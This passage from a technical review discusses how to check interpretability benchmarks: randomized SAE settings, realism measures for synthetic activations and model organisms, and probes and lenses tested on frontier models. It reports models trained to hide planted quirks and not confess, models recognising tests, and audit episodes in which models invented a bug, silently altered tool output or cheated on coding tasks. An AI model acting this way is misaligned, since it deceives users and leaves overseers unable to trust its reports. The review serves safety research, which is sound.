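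A measure's settings can matter as much as the data. When Chanin raised the batch size for training SCR's probes from 16 to 64 and changed nothing else, SCR's correlation with MCC on the standard model fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

### Designing a randomized benchmark

A robustness test needs a conclusion that is precise enough to fail, such as "Matryoshka SAEs have a higher F1 than BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents". For each configuration ξ, the researcher trains both designs on the same data and records the margin:

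Δ(ξ) = F1 of Matryoshka − F1 of BatchTopK

For an auditing tool, the margin could be the auditor's success rate with the tool minus its success rate without it.

#### Settings and ranges

The ranges below are suggested starting points. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit, nobody knows the right values for a real language model, so the ranges should cover plausible values, not just convenient ones.

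| Benchmark | Setting | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| Generated activations | Crowding | 256 to 1,536 dimensions for 16,384 features |
| | Firing rates | 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard rates |
| | Standard deviation of firing strength | 0.25 to 2 |
| | Typical correlation between features | 0 to 0.4 |
| | Hierarchy | None, shallow or deep |
| | Number of latents | From a sixteenth of the number of features to all of them |
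| | SAE training | At least two reasonable recipes |
| Model organisms | Training method | Preference pairs, transcripts, documents, integrated training or distillation |
| | Unrelated data mixed in | None, an equal amount or ten times as much |
| | Behaviour | One with its own vocabulary, or one that can appear in any conversation |
| | Quirk expression rate | About 10%, 30% or 75% |
| | Training not to confess | None, by imitation or with KTO |
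| | Base model | Two model families, each in two sizes |

Some ranges require changing the generator. To reach typical correlations of 0.4, for example, a researcher could use five shared factors and scale each feature's weights separately, so that one extreme feature doesn't limit all the others. Capping the standard deviation of firing strength at 2 means that at most about 2% of a feature's firings disappear.

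For model organisms, the quirk expression rate is a separate setting, so that researchers don't mistake a weak behaviour for an effect of the training method.

#### Sampling configurations

Randomizing all the settings at once is better than changing one at a time, which can't reveal interactions between them. But if each setting is drawn independently, some combinations may make no sense, such as a "golden retriever" feature that fires more often than "dog". *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible combinations can teach a robot the wrong lessons, and recommends building in the dependencies between parameters. A researcher can do the same by setting rules for rejecting combinations before seeing any results.

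The options for model organisms allow 1,080 combinations, far too many to train. It is more realistic to train a sample of about 30 in which each option appears roughly equally often. This can show which settings matter most, although it will miss many interactions between them.

Testing more configurations supports a stronger conclusion. If one SAE design beats another in all n randomly drawn configurations, we can be 95% confident that it loses in at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the range. This bound is about 10% for 30 configurations and 5% for 59. Testing 30 configurations is practical with generated activations. Training two SAE designs with three random seeds each for every configuration takes 180 runs, or 45 to 60 hours on one GPU at the speed Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

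Anyone who uses the results to improve a method should hold out some configurations for a final test. Otherwise the method may adapt to the randomized benchmark, as it could to a fixed one.

#### Reporting the results

Suppose Matryoshka SAEs lead by 0.06 in 24 of 30 configurations and trail by 0.09 in the other six. Reporting only the average lead of 0.03 would hide the fact that the better design depends on the configuration. The worst case (−0.09) and the standard deviation (about 0.06) reveal it. If the six failures are all configurations with strong correlations, the next step is to check whether features in real models are that strongly correlated.

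The average also depends on how often the researcher samples each part of the range, and there is no agreed way to choose this. The worst case depends less on that choice, but it tends to get worse as the number of configurations grows, so reports should include that number. The worst case also partly reflects noise, because the lowest of 30 noisy results is usually lower than the true value for that configuration. Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the worst configuration with new seeds and reporting the new result. They should also report the margin at the standard setting, so that readers can compare it with earlier work.

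### What variation cannot cover

Randomization can only produce variations that the simulator's equations allow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for a walking robot. Changing the simulator's friction, masses or damping has the same effect as adding an extra force at each joint, and the equations limit which forces these changes can produce. If the difference between the simulator and the real robot corresponds to a force outside that set, no range of settings will reproduce it.

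They tested this by adding springs, which the training simulator had never included, to the joints of a simulated humanoid. Without the springs, a policy trained with ordinary randomization walked at 0.42 metres per second, well below its target of 0.8. With the springs, it collapsed in two of three training runs and stood still in the third. On the physical robot, policies trained with ordinary randomization worked on the laboratory floor, but all of them fell on a soft gym mat.

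SynthSAEBench has a similar limit, because every activation it generates is a sum of fixed directions drawn largely at random. Changing the correlations, firing rates or hierarchy doesn't alter this. Researchers have found that real language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and none of these settings would produce that arrangement. An SAE design could therefore perform best in all 30 configurations and still handle such features badly.

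Cha and colleagues partly overcame this limit by replacing the randomized settings with forces from small neural networks, which were given new random weights at the start of each episode. These forces can take many more forms than the simulator's equations allow. Policies trained with them crossed the gym mat in every run and walked at 0.36 metres per second with the springs. That speed is less than half the target, so even a much wider range of forces does not cover every condition.

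A comparable experiment for SAEs would distort the generated activations with small random networks, so that features were no longer exactly straight directions. It is harder to think of an equivalent for model organisms. Every training method in the table starts with someone choosing a behaviour and preparing data to produce it, whereas a frontier model can acquire flaws by accident.

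## Checking realism

Varying a benchmark's settings helps only if some of the variants resemble reality. Researchers can check the resemblance directly by comparing synthetic material with the real material it stands for. This is much easier than measuring predictivity, because it doesn't require scoring any tools on a real model.

### Measures from robotics and their counterparts

Aljalbout and colleagues describe several measures of the reality gap. One of them, replay error, tests a simulator's dynamics. Engineers record what a real robot does, feed the same actions to the simulated robot, and average the squared distance between the two sets of states:

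E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real)‖²

Here T is the number of time steps and sₜ is the state at step t, such as the positions of the joints. Recordings from earlier runs are enough, so the check needs no new experiments on the robot.

For camera images, engineers often compare whole collections. They pass simulated and real images through a trained vision network, which turns each image into a vector, and then measure how far apart the two sets of vectors are. A common choice is the Fréchet distance:

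FD = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(Σᵣ^½ Σₛ Σᵣ^½)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and simulated. μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' entries vary together. Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. For single numbers, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Both measures have rough counterparts in interpretability.

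| In robotics | Activations | Text | Whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the same actions | Insert synthetic activations into the model and compare its response | Give one model matched synthetic and real prompts | Give a model organism and its original model the same ordinary prompts |
| Compare collections of images | Measure the distance between generated and real activations | Test whether a reader can tell synthetic transcripts from real ones | Test whether a reader can tell the organism's answers from the original model's |

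### Generated activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models to produce activations like those of two Llama models. They then calculated Fréchet distances between sets of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated activations.

| Compared with real activations | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
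| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The first row gives the lowest distance to expect. Two finite samples of real activations never match perfectly, so the minimum for the larger model is 2.60. Luo and colleagues also plotted that model's activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and the real and generated points looked nearly identical. The Fréchet distance was still more than twice the minimum, so a plot of two directions out of 4,096 can miss considerable differences.

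*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) explains that the Fréchet distance treats both collections of activations as normal distributions and reduces the comparison to one number, which doesn't show where they differ. Random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would therefore score almost perfectly, whatever the shape of the real distribution.

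Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested such points directly in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took a real activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small, moved it in small steps towards a target, and recorded how far the final layer's activations shifted. The shift is usually small at first and then grows abruptly. They noted the step at which it grew fastest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of target.

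| Target | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real targets (KS statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Random point with the same average and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| SAE latents replaced by others that fire about as often | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| SAE latents also chosen to have similar angles to one another | 43.5 | 0.11 |

The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical. The Fréchet distance could hardly distinguish the random points from real activations, but GPT-2 clearly responds differently to them. Matching the angles between latents made the synthetic activations much more realistic. SynthSAEBench leaves out most of this structure, because its directions are random apart from a slight adjustment.

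The best synthetic activations failed a second test, however. When the researchers moved a real activation in a random direction, GPT-2's output barely changed at first, as though the network were correcting small errors. This stable region was less pronounced around all the synthetic activations. Giglemiani and colleagues had chosen their recipe because it did best on the first test, so the second was a fairer check. Both tests covered only one early layer of a small model. Neither can be run on SynthSAEBench as it stands, because its activations don't belong to any network.

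### The classifier test

A more flexible check is to train a classifier to tell synthetic samples from real ones, then test it on samples it hasn't seen. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) uses the classifier's accuracy on these held-out samples as a detection score. With equal numbers of each kind, an accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no usable difference. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses AUROC in the same way, where 0.5 is chance level.

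The test has a useful link to tool performance. Let D be the largest possible difference between how often any yes-or-no reading is positive on real data and on synthetic data. The best possible classifier then has an accuracy of

A = (1 + D)/2

If the best possible classifier can tell synthetic activations from real ones with 55% accuracy, D is 0.10. A probe that flags 20% of the synthetic activations must then flag between 10% and 30% of the real ones. But researchers know only the accuracy of the classifier they trained, and another might be much more accurate. A result of 55% therefore shows that D is at least 0.10 but doesn't set an upper limit.

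If D is zero, the probe flags equally many synthetic and real samples, but it may not be equally accurate on both. For example, the flagged statements might all be lies in the synthetic data but include jokes and role-play in the real data. The classifier can't detect this difference because it compares activations without using their correct labels.

Small samples can also hide differences between real and synthetic data. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) uses a one-sided binomial test to decide whether a classifier beats chance, defined as the share of the larger group. With 100 real and 100 synthetic held-out samples, the classifier needs at least 113 correct answers to beat chance at the 5% level. If its true accuracy is 55%, it will get that many only about 36% of the time. With 2,000 samples, the test would almost always detect the difference.

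Failing to find a difference between synthetic and real examples is weak evidence that none exists. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, found no significant difference in title length, number of authors or year for six of nine types of error. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, and it concludes that equivalence remains untested. Reporting an upper limit on the difference is more informative. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 100 of 200 samples as synthetic or real, its true accuracy is below about 56%, with 95% confidence.

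### Can models tell that a prompt is a test?

For prompts and transcripts, the classifier can be a language model, often the model under test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five closed questions about each transcript and scored it by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each closed-source family.

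Some of this success may come from differences in the mix of tasks. Models worked as agents in about 24% of the evaluation transcripts, compared with 44% of those from real use. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent transcript real would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.60.

Realism scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Six models each judged real-use transcripts written by all six, and every judge rated those from Claude models as more typical of real use. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have explained none. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages with another model did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues therefore recommend taking real transcripts from the same model family as the judge. Using a fixed set of questions also lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with a set chosen for each model.

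*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the clues that models mention into four groups:

- rigid formats, such as multiple-choice questions
- invented details, such as mock websites
- recognition of a known benchmark
- reasoning about why someone would ask such a question

A benchmark builder can remove the first two fairly easily. The fourth is harder to remove, because a scenario designed to tempt a model into misbehaving may seem suspicious however well it is written.

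Another way to score realism is to read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count any explicit mention of a possible test as at least moderate awareness, even if the model is unsure. This method misses models that recognise a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead applied linear probes to the internal activations of six models. In all six, the probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

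That result is a warning for interpretability research. Suppose a team trains a deception probe on deceptive answers from staged scenarios and honest answers from ordinary chats. The probe could learn to detect staging, score well on the benchmark, and then miss deception in real use.

### Five criteria for model organisms

Wang and colleagues propose the most complete set of realism checks for model organisms so far. They compare each organism with the base model it was made from.

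| Criterion | How they measure it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | Share of responses with the planted behaviour, with and without the trigger | High with it, low without it |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and sometimes on a test in the organism's own field | Same as the base model |
| Chat quality | A language model grades answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench | Same as the base model |
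| Naturalness of reasoning | A language model guesses whether the organism or the base model wrote a solution to a maths problem | 50% correct |
| Naturalness of activations | Share of tokens related to the planted behaviour among those decoded from the activation difference on web text | 0% |

The fourth criterion is a classifier test. The judge sees a few labelled pairs of solutions and then classifies 100 new ones. All come from problems that both models solved, so the judge can identify the organism only by its reasoning. If d is the judge's accuracy, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. An accuracy of 77% gives a score of 0.46. The fifth criterion uses the activation differences on unrelated text described earlier.

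All 11 earlier studies that the team reviewed reported the behaviour rate, but none fully reported general chat quality. Arcadia Alignment's tests suggest that this omission matters, since many organisms kept most of their MMLU score but followed instructions less well, predicted web text less accurately and had less consistent preferences than their base models. Critics replied that some of this is to be expected, since planted behaviours such as flattery or poetic writing may make a model follow precise instructions less well. One organism used its thinking format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. According to one reply, its developers had trained it without reasoning, which probably explains the drop.

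#### Logit-lens success in the Lottery organisms

Wang and colleagues reanalyzed the 19 OLMo organisms from the Lottery study, comparing each organism only with others that had the same quirk. MMLU scores had a rank correlation of +0.76 with how clearly the logit lens revealed the quirk (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92). The correlation was +0.61 for chat quality and +0.58 for naturalness of reasoning. Quirks therefore tended to be easier to read in less damaged models, though one might have expected the opposite.

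Only these three of the 16 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and all three were for the logit lens without a reference model. With a reference model, the logit lens's correlation with MMLU was only +0.16, and the correlation for activation oracles was slightly negative.

Training method probably explains most of the +0.76. Organisms trained on preference pairs had both higher MMLU scores and more readable quirks than those trained on transcripts or documents. Among the submarine organisms, the two trained on transcripts had the same logit-lens score, although one kept 98% of the base model's MMLU score and the other 92%. Knowledge may therefore have no effect of its own on readability.

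#### Pando

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses 720 model organisms built from Gemma-2-2B, each with a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

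| Information given to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributes to the decision, was the best tool when the model gave no truthful explanation. But a simple program that took a vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions scored 76% to 79% without using the model's internals. Knowing what kind of rule to expect was therefore enough to match much of the tool's advantage.

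The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues present this result as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. Like other one-sided arguments, this one depends on the model organisms being no harder to interpret than real models.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. They checked 80 of the car-buying models that had learned no explanation. Chat quality was 86% of the base model's, and the natural-reasoning score was only 47%. When they planted the same rules with preference training, these figures rose to about 94% and 88%. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most, and changes in the realism scores explained 25% of the variance in its improvement. For relevance patching, better chat quality was associated with lower accuracy, although that result was not significant after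 correction. Realism might therefore affect the ranking of tools as well as their scores.

In the same study, differences in rule complexity produced a misleading correlation between how capable a model was and how easy it was to audit. Among the original 80 models, more capable ones seemed easier to audit with every tool that involved a language model. The pattern was just as strong for the agent that saw only the ten decisions, which a model's general knowledge could not have affected. Some trees with three levels reduce to a single condition, such as "buy if the car is used". Simple rules like this are easier to guess, and planting them does less damage to the model. After the researchers controlled for complexity, the correlations nearly vanished. Comparing each original model with its retrained version avoids this problem because both have the same rule.

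#### Biased medical models

Wang and colleagues also trained model organisms from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They planted biases toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 candidates, 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger, and rarely enough without it, to qualify.

The table shows how realism scores correlate with the share of Jacobian-lens tokens that relate to the bias.

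| Planted bias | Knowledge | Chat quality | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (61 models) | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender (59 models) | +0.11 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age (43 models) | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

More realistic models revealed more about the race bias and, if anything, less about the gender and age biases. All three correlations for race remained significant after correction, as did the correlations with chat quality for gender and age. Nobody has explained why the sign changes, so researchers can't yet use a realism score to tell whether a benchmark makes a tool look too good or too bad.

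Realism scores are even more weakly linked to the results of actual audits. An auditing agent questioned each organism, with or without one of three white-box tools, and another model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5. Only one of the 60 correlations between realism scores and these grades remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. How often an organism mentioned the bias in its own reasoning predicted success much better, with a correlation of +0.79 in audits without white-box tools.

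### Training more realistic organisms

Wang and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from these experiments. The first is to use preference training instead of imitation. On the medical models, preference training preserved more of the base model's accuracy on medical questions for all three biases.

They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Organisms trained with one chat dataset picked up its formatting and used bullet points in 11% of their maths solutions, compared with 1.5% for the base model. But mixing raised medical accuracy in four of the six comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing to weaken traces in the activations, but the medical organisms had almost none to begin with. Whether mixing is worthwhile therefore depends on which flaw an organism has.

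The last recommendation is to merge the organism with its base model by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

In one organism with the age bias, the behaviour was as frequent at q = 0.8 as before merging, but too rare at q = 0.6 and below. Merged models had the highest average realism score for every bias, but their lead over models given ordinary preference training was at most 0.012.

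This improvement is partly built into the scores, which count similarity to the base model as realism and so tend to rise as organisms move towards it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could optimise these scores without making organisms more realistic, and Arcadia Alignment gives the same warning about its own tests. Arcadia Alignment also distinguishes realistic behaviour from realistic training, where training is realistic if the flaw could have arisen in a plausible development process. None of the five criteria measures realistic training.

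### Why realism cannot certify a benchmark

A benchmark can be unrealistic and still predictive. Suppose a researcher adds the same large constant to every synthetic activation. A classifier could tell them from real activations every time, but a tool that subtracts the average activation first would give the same results as before. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues describe work in which controllers performed better with simulator settings chosen for good control than with the most physically likely settings.

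More realism can make synthetic data less useful. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024) describes a generator whose samples a classifier could tell from real data with 59% accuracy. A more complex generator lowered that accuracy to nearly 50%, but models trained on its data had a worse balance between fairness and accuracy, perhaps because the samples reproduced the biases of the real data. Kadian and colleagues' simulator also became less predictive when they added realistic movement errors.

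Realism scores count differences between synthetic and real targets that don't affect any tool's results, and they can miss the one difference that does. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate by removing the difference and scoring the tools again. If a tool's score changes, the original benchmark was misleading for that tool and needs repair. If the score stays the same, the difference probably doesn't matter for that tool. A pass shows only that one set of measurements found no problem. Showing that synthetic results predict real ones still requires comparing the same tools' scores on both kinds of target.

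The checks below run roughly from the simplest to the most demanding. Some apply only to activations or only to model organisms.

| Step | Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match real and synthetic samples for topic, length, type of task and the model that wrote them | A difference in the comparison data that looks like a lack of realism |
| 2 | Measure the planted behaviour with and without its trigger | A behaviour that is too weak or appears everywhere |
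| 3 | Run an agent that sees only the model's answers, and record how complex each planted behaviour is | Success that comes from easy guessing |
| 4 | Calculate the Fréchet distance, and compare it with the distance between two real samples | Activations with the wrong scale, average or covariance |
| 5 | Train a classifier on at least 2,000 samples, test it on 2,000 more, and report an upper limit on its accuracy | Visible artefacts, and small samples that hide them |
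| 6 | Insert synthetic activations into the model and compare its responses | Activations with the right statistics that the network processes differently |
| 7 | Compare knowledge, chat quality, instruction following and reasoning with the base model | General damage from training |
| 8 | Collect free text and activation differences on unrelated prompts | Training data or planted behaviour that leaks out |
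| 9 | Ask the target model whether the prompts are tests, and train a probe for the same distinction | Tools that detect staging instead of the intended property |
| 10 | Repeat the evaluation with a realism check that played no part in building the benchmark | A benchmark tuned to pass the other checks |

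## Testing transfer on frontier models

Researchers have scored most interpretability methods on models far smaller than the ones people use. The SAE comparisons relied mainly on Gemma-2-2B, the Lottery organisms have about a billion parameters, and the largest model in MIB's comparison with a planted circuit has 8 billion. AuditBench reached 70 billion. Beam, a recent model from Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of Claude and Gemini.

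Frontier models are larger than the models used in synthetic benchmarks. They also work as agents over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and they often recognise when someone is testing them. A method could transfer well to a larger model and still fail on a long transcript.

The best evidence at this scale concerns probes, because some of the properties they detect are visible in the text. For example, a reader can judge whether a user asked for help with a cyberattack, so researchers can label real conversations and score probes against those labels, which they can't do for most other methods.

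### Probes trained on synthetic text

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the paired trials that roboticists run. The team trained probes to detect cyber misuse from Beam's activations. An automated attacker produced the synthetic conversations. It is a language model that pursues a harmful goal by talking to a target model and rewinds the conversation when an approach fails. About four-fifths of the other test conversations came from deployment and the rest from two outside suppliers. A language model divided every conversation into short passages and labelled each one harmful or harmless.

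The table shows partial AUROC, which covers only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless passages. Chance is still 0.5.

| Probe | Synthetic training, synthetic test | Synthetic training, deployment and supplier test | Mixed training, deployment and supplier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (carries a memory from token to token) | 0.937 | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Token by token | 0.905 | 0.647 | 0.774 |
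| Attention (weighted average over tokens) | 0.854 | 0.625 | 0.713 |

Each synthetically trained probe scored 0.23 to 0.26 lower on real conversations, which left it with less than half of its advantage over chance. The ranking stayed the same, so anyone who picked the best probe using synthetic conversations would have picked correctly. However, three methods could easily keep their order by luck. The researchers had also tuned their main versions of these probes on validation data that included real conversations, which may have helped the ranking to hold. And because the same judge labelled both sets of conversations, any bias it has could affect both scores in the same way.

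Mixed training narrowed the drop even though the mixed set was slightly smaller than the synthetic one. For the recurrent probe, it recovered 0.138 of the 0.239 lost. The rest of the loss is probably due to harder conversations or less reliable labels.

The simulated tools seem to have caused little of the drop. In some synthetic conversations, a language model made up the results of the target's commands, while in others the commands really ran. When tested on real results, probes trained on made-up results scored only 0.012 lower than probes trained on real ones, which is within noise. Training on conversations produced by another model, DeepSeek V4.1, lowered scores on Beam's own conversations by more, 0.029. Both effects are small compared with the loss on deployment data, so the synthetic conversations probably left out kinds of misuse or harmless work that occur in practice.

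Alarm thresholds transferred poorly even for the final recurrent probe, which was trained on all the sources. A developer who relied on the synthetic results would misjudge both how many harmful conversations the probe missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. At a threshold chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic conversations but only 72.7% of harmful deployment ones. With the limit raised to 5%, it caught 97.8% and 92.5%, respectively. The 5% threshold flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations, but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset.

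#### Covering more kinds of conversation

Other work supports the explanation that synthetic training data often omits relevant cases. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. For each property, Checkervarty divided the data into four to six kinds of conversation, trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others. The table gives the typical AUROC within generated text and within samples from the evaluation datasets.

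| Property | Generated text | Evaluation datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Tests on generated text overstated how well the probes generalized, but they correctly ranked the three properties by how well their probes generalized. A researcher could therefore use a generated set to find which properties need more varied training data, without trusting the scores themselves.

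For instructions, training a probe on one kind of failure does little to help it detect another, because failures such as refusing without good reason and embellishing a source have little in common. Probes trained on 590 samples from a prompt that described only the general concept averaged an AUROC of 0.71, while the same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on the evaluation data. More samples of the same kinds wouldn't have closed that gap, so the budget is better spent on listing the relevant kinds of conversation and getting samples of each.

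Transfer worked relatively well for probes that detect high-stakes situations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on about 8,000 samples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural text. The average AUROC was 0.887 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Performance didn't fall with size, but two model families and three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

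The average also overstates how well the probe would work in use. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. Further training on as few as 32 samples from the target setting improved the probes.

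#### Longer prompts

A probe can also fail because of its design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash without long prompts, then tested them on prompts that approached a million tokens. An attention probe missed 10% of short cyberattack requests and 88% of long ones. Its score is a weighted average over all tokens, so hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code can outweigh a short harmful request.

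Training the same probe on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. A new design reduced them to 3.0% without long training prompts. It averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which harmless text elsewhere can't lower.

The published error rates allow a rough test of whether results on short prompts predict results on long ones. Each probe's combined error is the share of attacks it missed plus the share of ordinary prompts it flagged, calculated separately for short and long prompts. Across the 12 probes trained without long prompts, the rank correlation between the short-prompt and long-prompt totals is 0.56, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.86. The best probe on short prompts was also the best on long ones, but the worst on short prompts came sixth on long ones. These results show that one change in the input can change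 how methods rank on a production model (one offered to users). They don't compare synthetic with real data, because the team built the long prompts by surrounding short requests with code.

### Reading production models

Tools that aim to reveal a model's unspoken reasoning are harder to check than probes for misuse, which detect something readers can confirm in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive published attempt to reveal such reasoning in production models. It introduced the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some tests on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

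The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activation h at token t affects the last layer at that token and all later ones, then averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

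The researchers needed prompts with a known intermediate step, so they wrote questions that left the step unstated, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens output at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. On six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered the expected step more reliably than the logit lens, which was close behind on two. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, did worst.

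The ranking of the lenses depends on the measure. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. Anyone who chose a lens using a next-token prediction benchmark would therefore have chosen the wrong one for finding intermediate steps. The team that invented the Jacobian lens also built the six prompt sets, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

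#### Planted and natural misbehaviour

Results from the same lens hint at how planted flaws differ from natural ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested a Claude variant that, like the model that puts chocolate into recipes, was trained to please reward models and hide it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the variant's answers, even when the prompt only asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the variant.

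Another variant was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on programming tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, its lens readings included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already prominent before the reinforcement learning. Part of the signal may therefore come from the documents' subject matter, and a model that learned to cheat without such documents might lack that part.

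In production models, the researchers found signals that were more confined to particular moments. During a pre-release audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The signal "panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared as it began to plan the invention. A tool that looks for a constant signal at the start of every answer could do well on the planted variants and still miss an episode like this. The researchers chose which transcripts and tokens to present, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

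Developers now cite such readings in their safety reports. Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for its users, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The analysis of the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its most capable model at the time, included SAEs. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers trained one at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features influenced its behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights the features related to concealment and strategic manipulation.

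The gradients help show whether a feature matters, but not whether its label is right. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" could activate on any text about manipulation, including text in which the model decides to avoid it.

### Substitutes for ground truth

To score these tools properly, researchers need cases where they have independent reasons to believe a particular answer. Three sources can supply such cases, each with a different weakness.

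#### Behaviour established by outside testing

A transcript can prove that a model edited a score file or invented a bug. Researchers can then test whether a tool detects the misconduct from the model's activations, preferably before it appears in the transcript.

But the transcript doesn't show what the model was thinking when it acted. In one audit, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't tell the user. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An analyst who already knew that the model had replaced the output could easily have taken the word as evidence of intent.

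To reduce this risk, the people or models that interpret the readings should not know which transcripts contain misconduct, and the set should include similar transcripts without it. Selection would still be a problem, because the cases come only from failures that ordinary testing can find, and a tool would be most useful for finding the failures that ordinary testing misses.

#### Facts from training records

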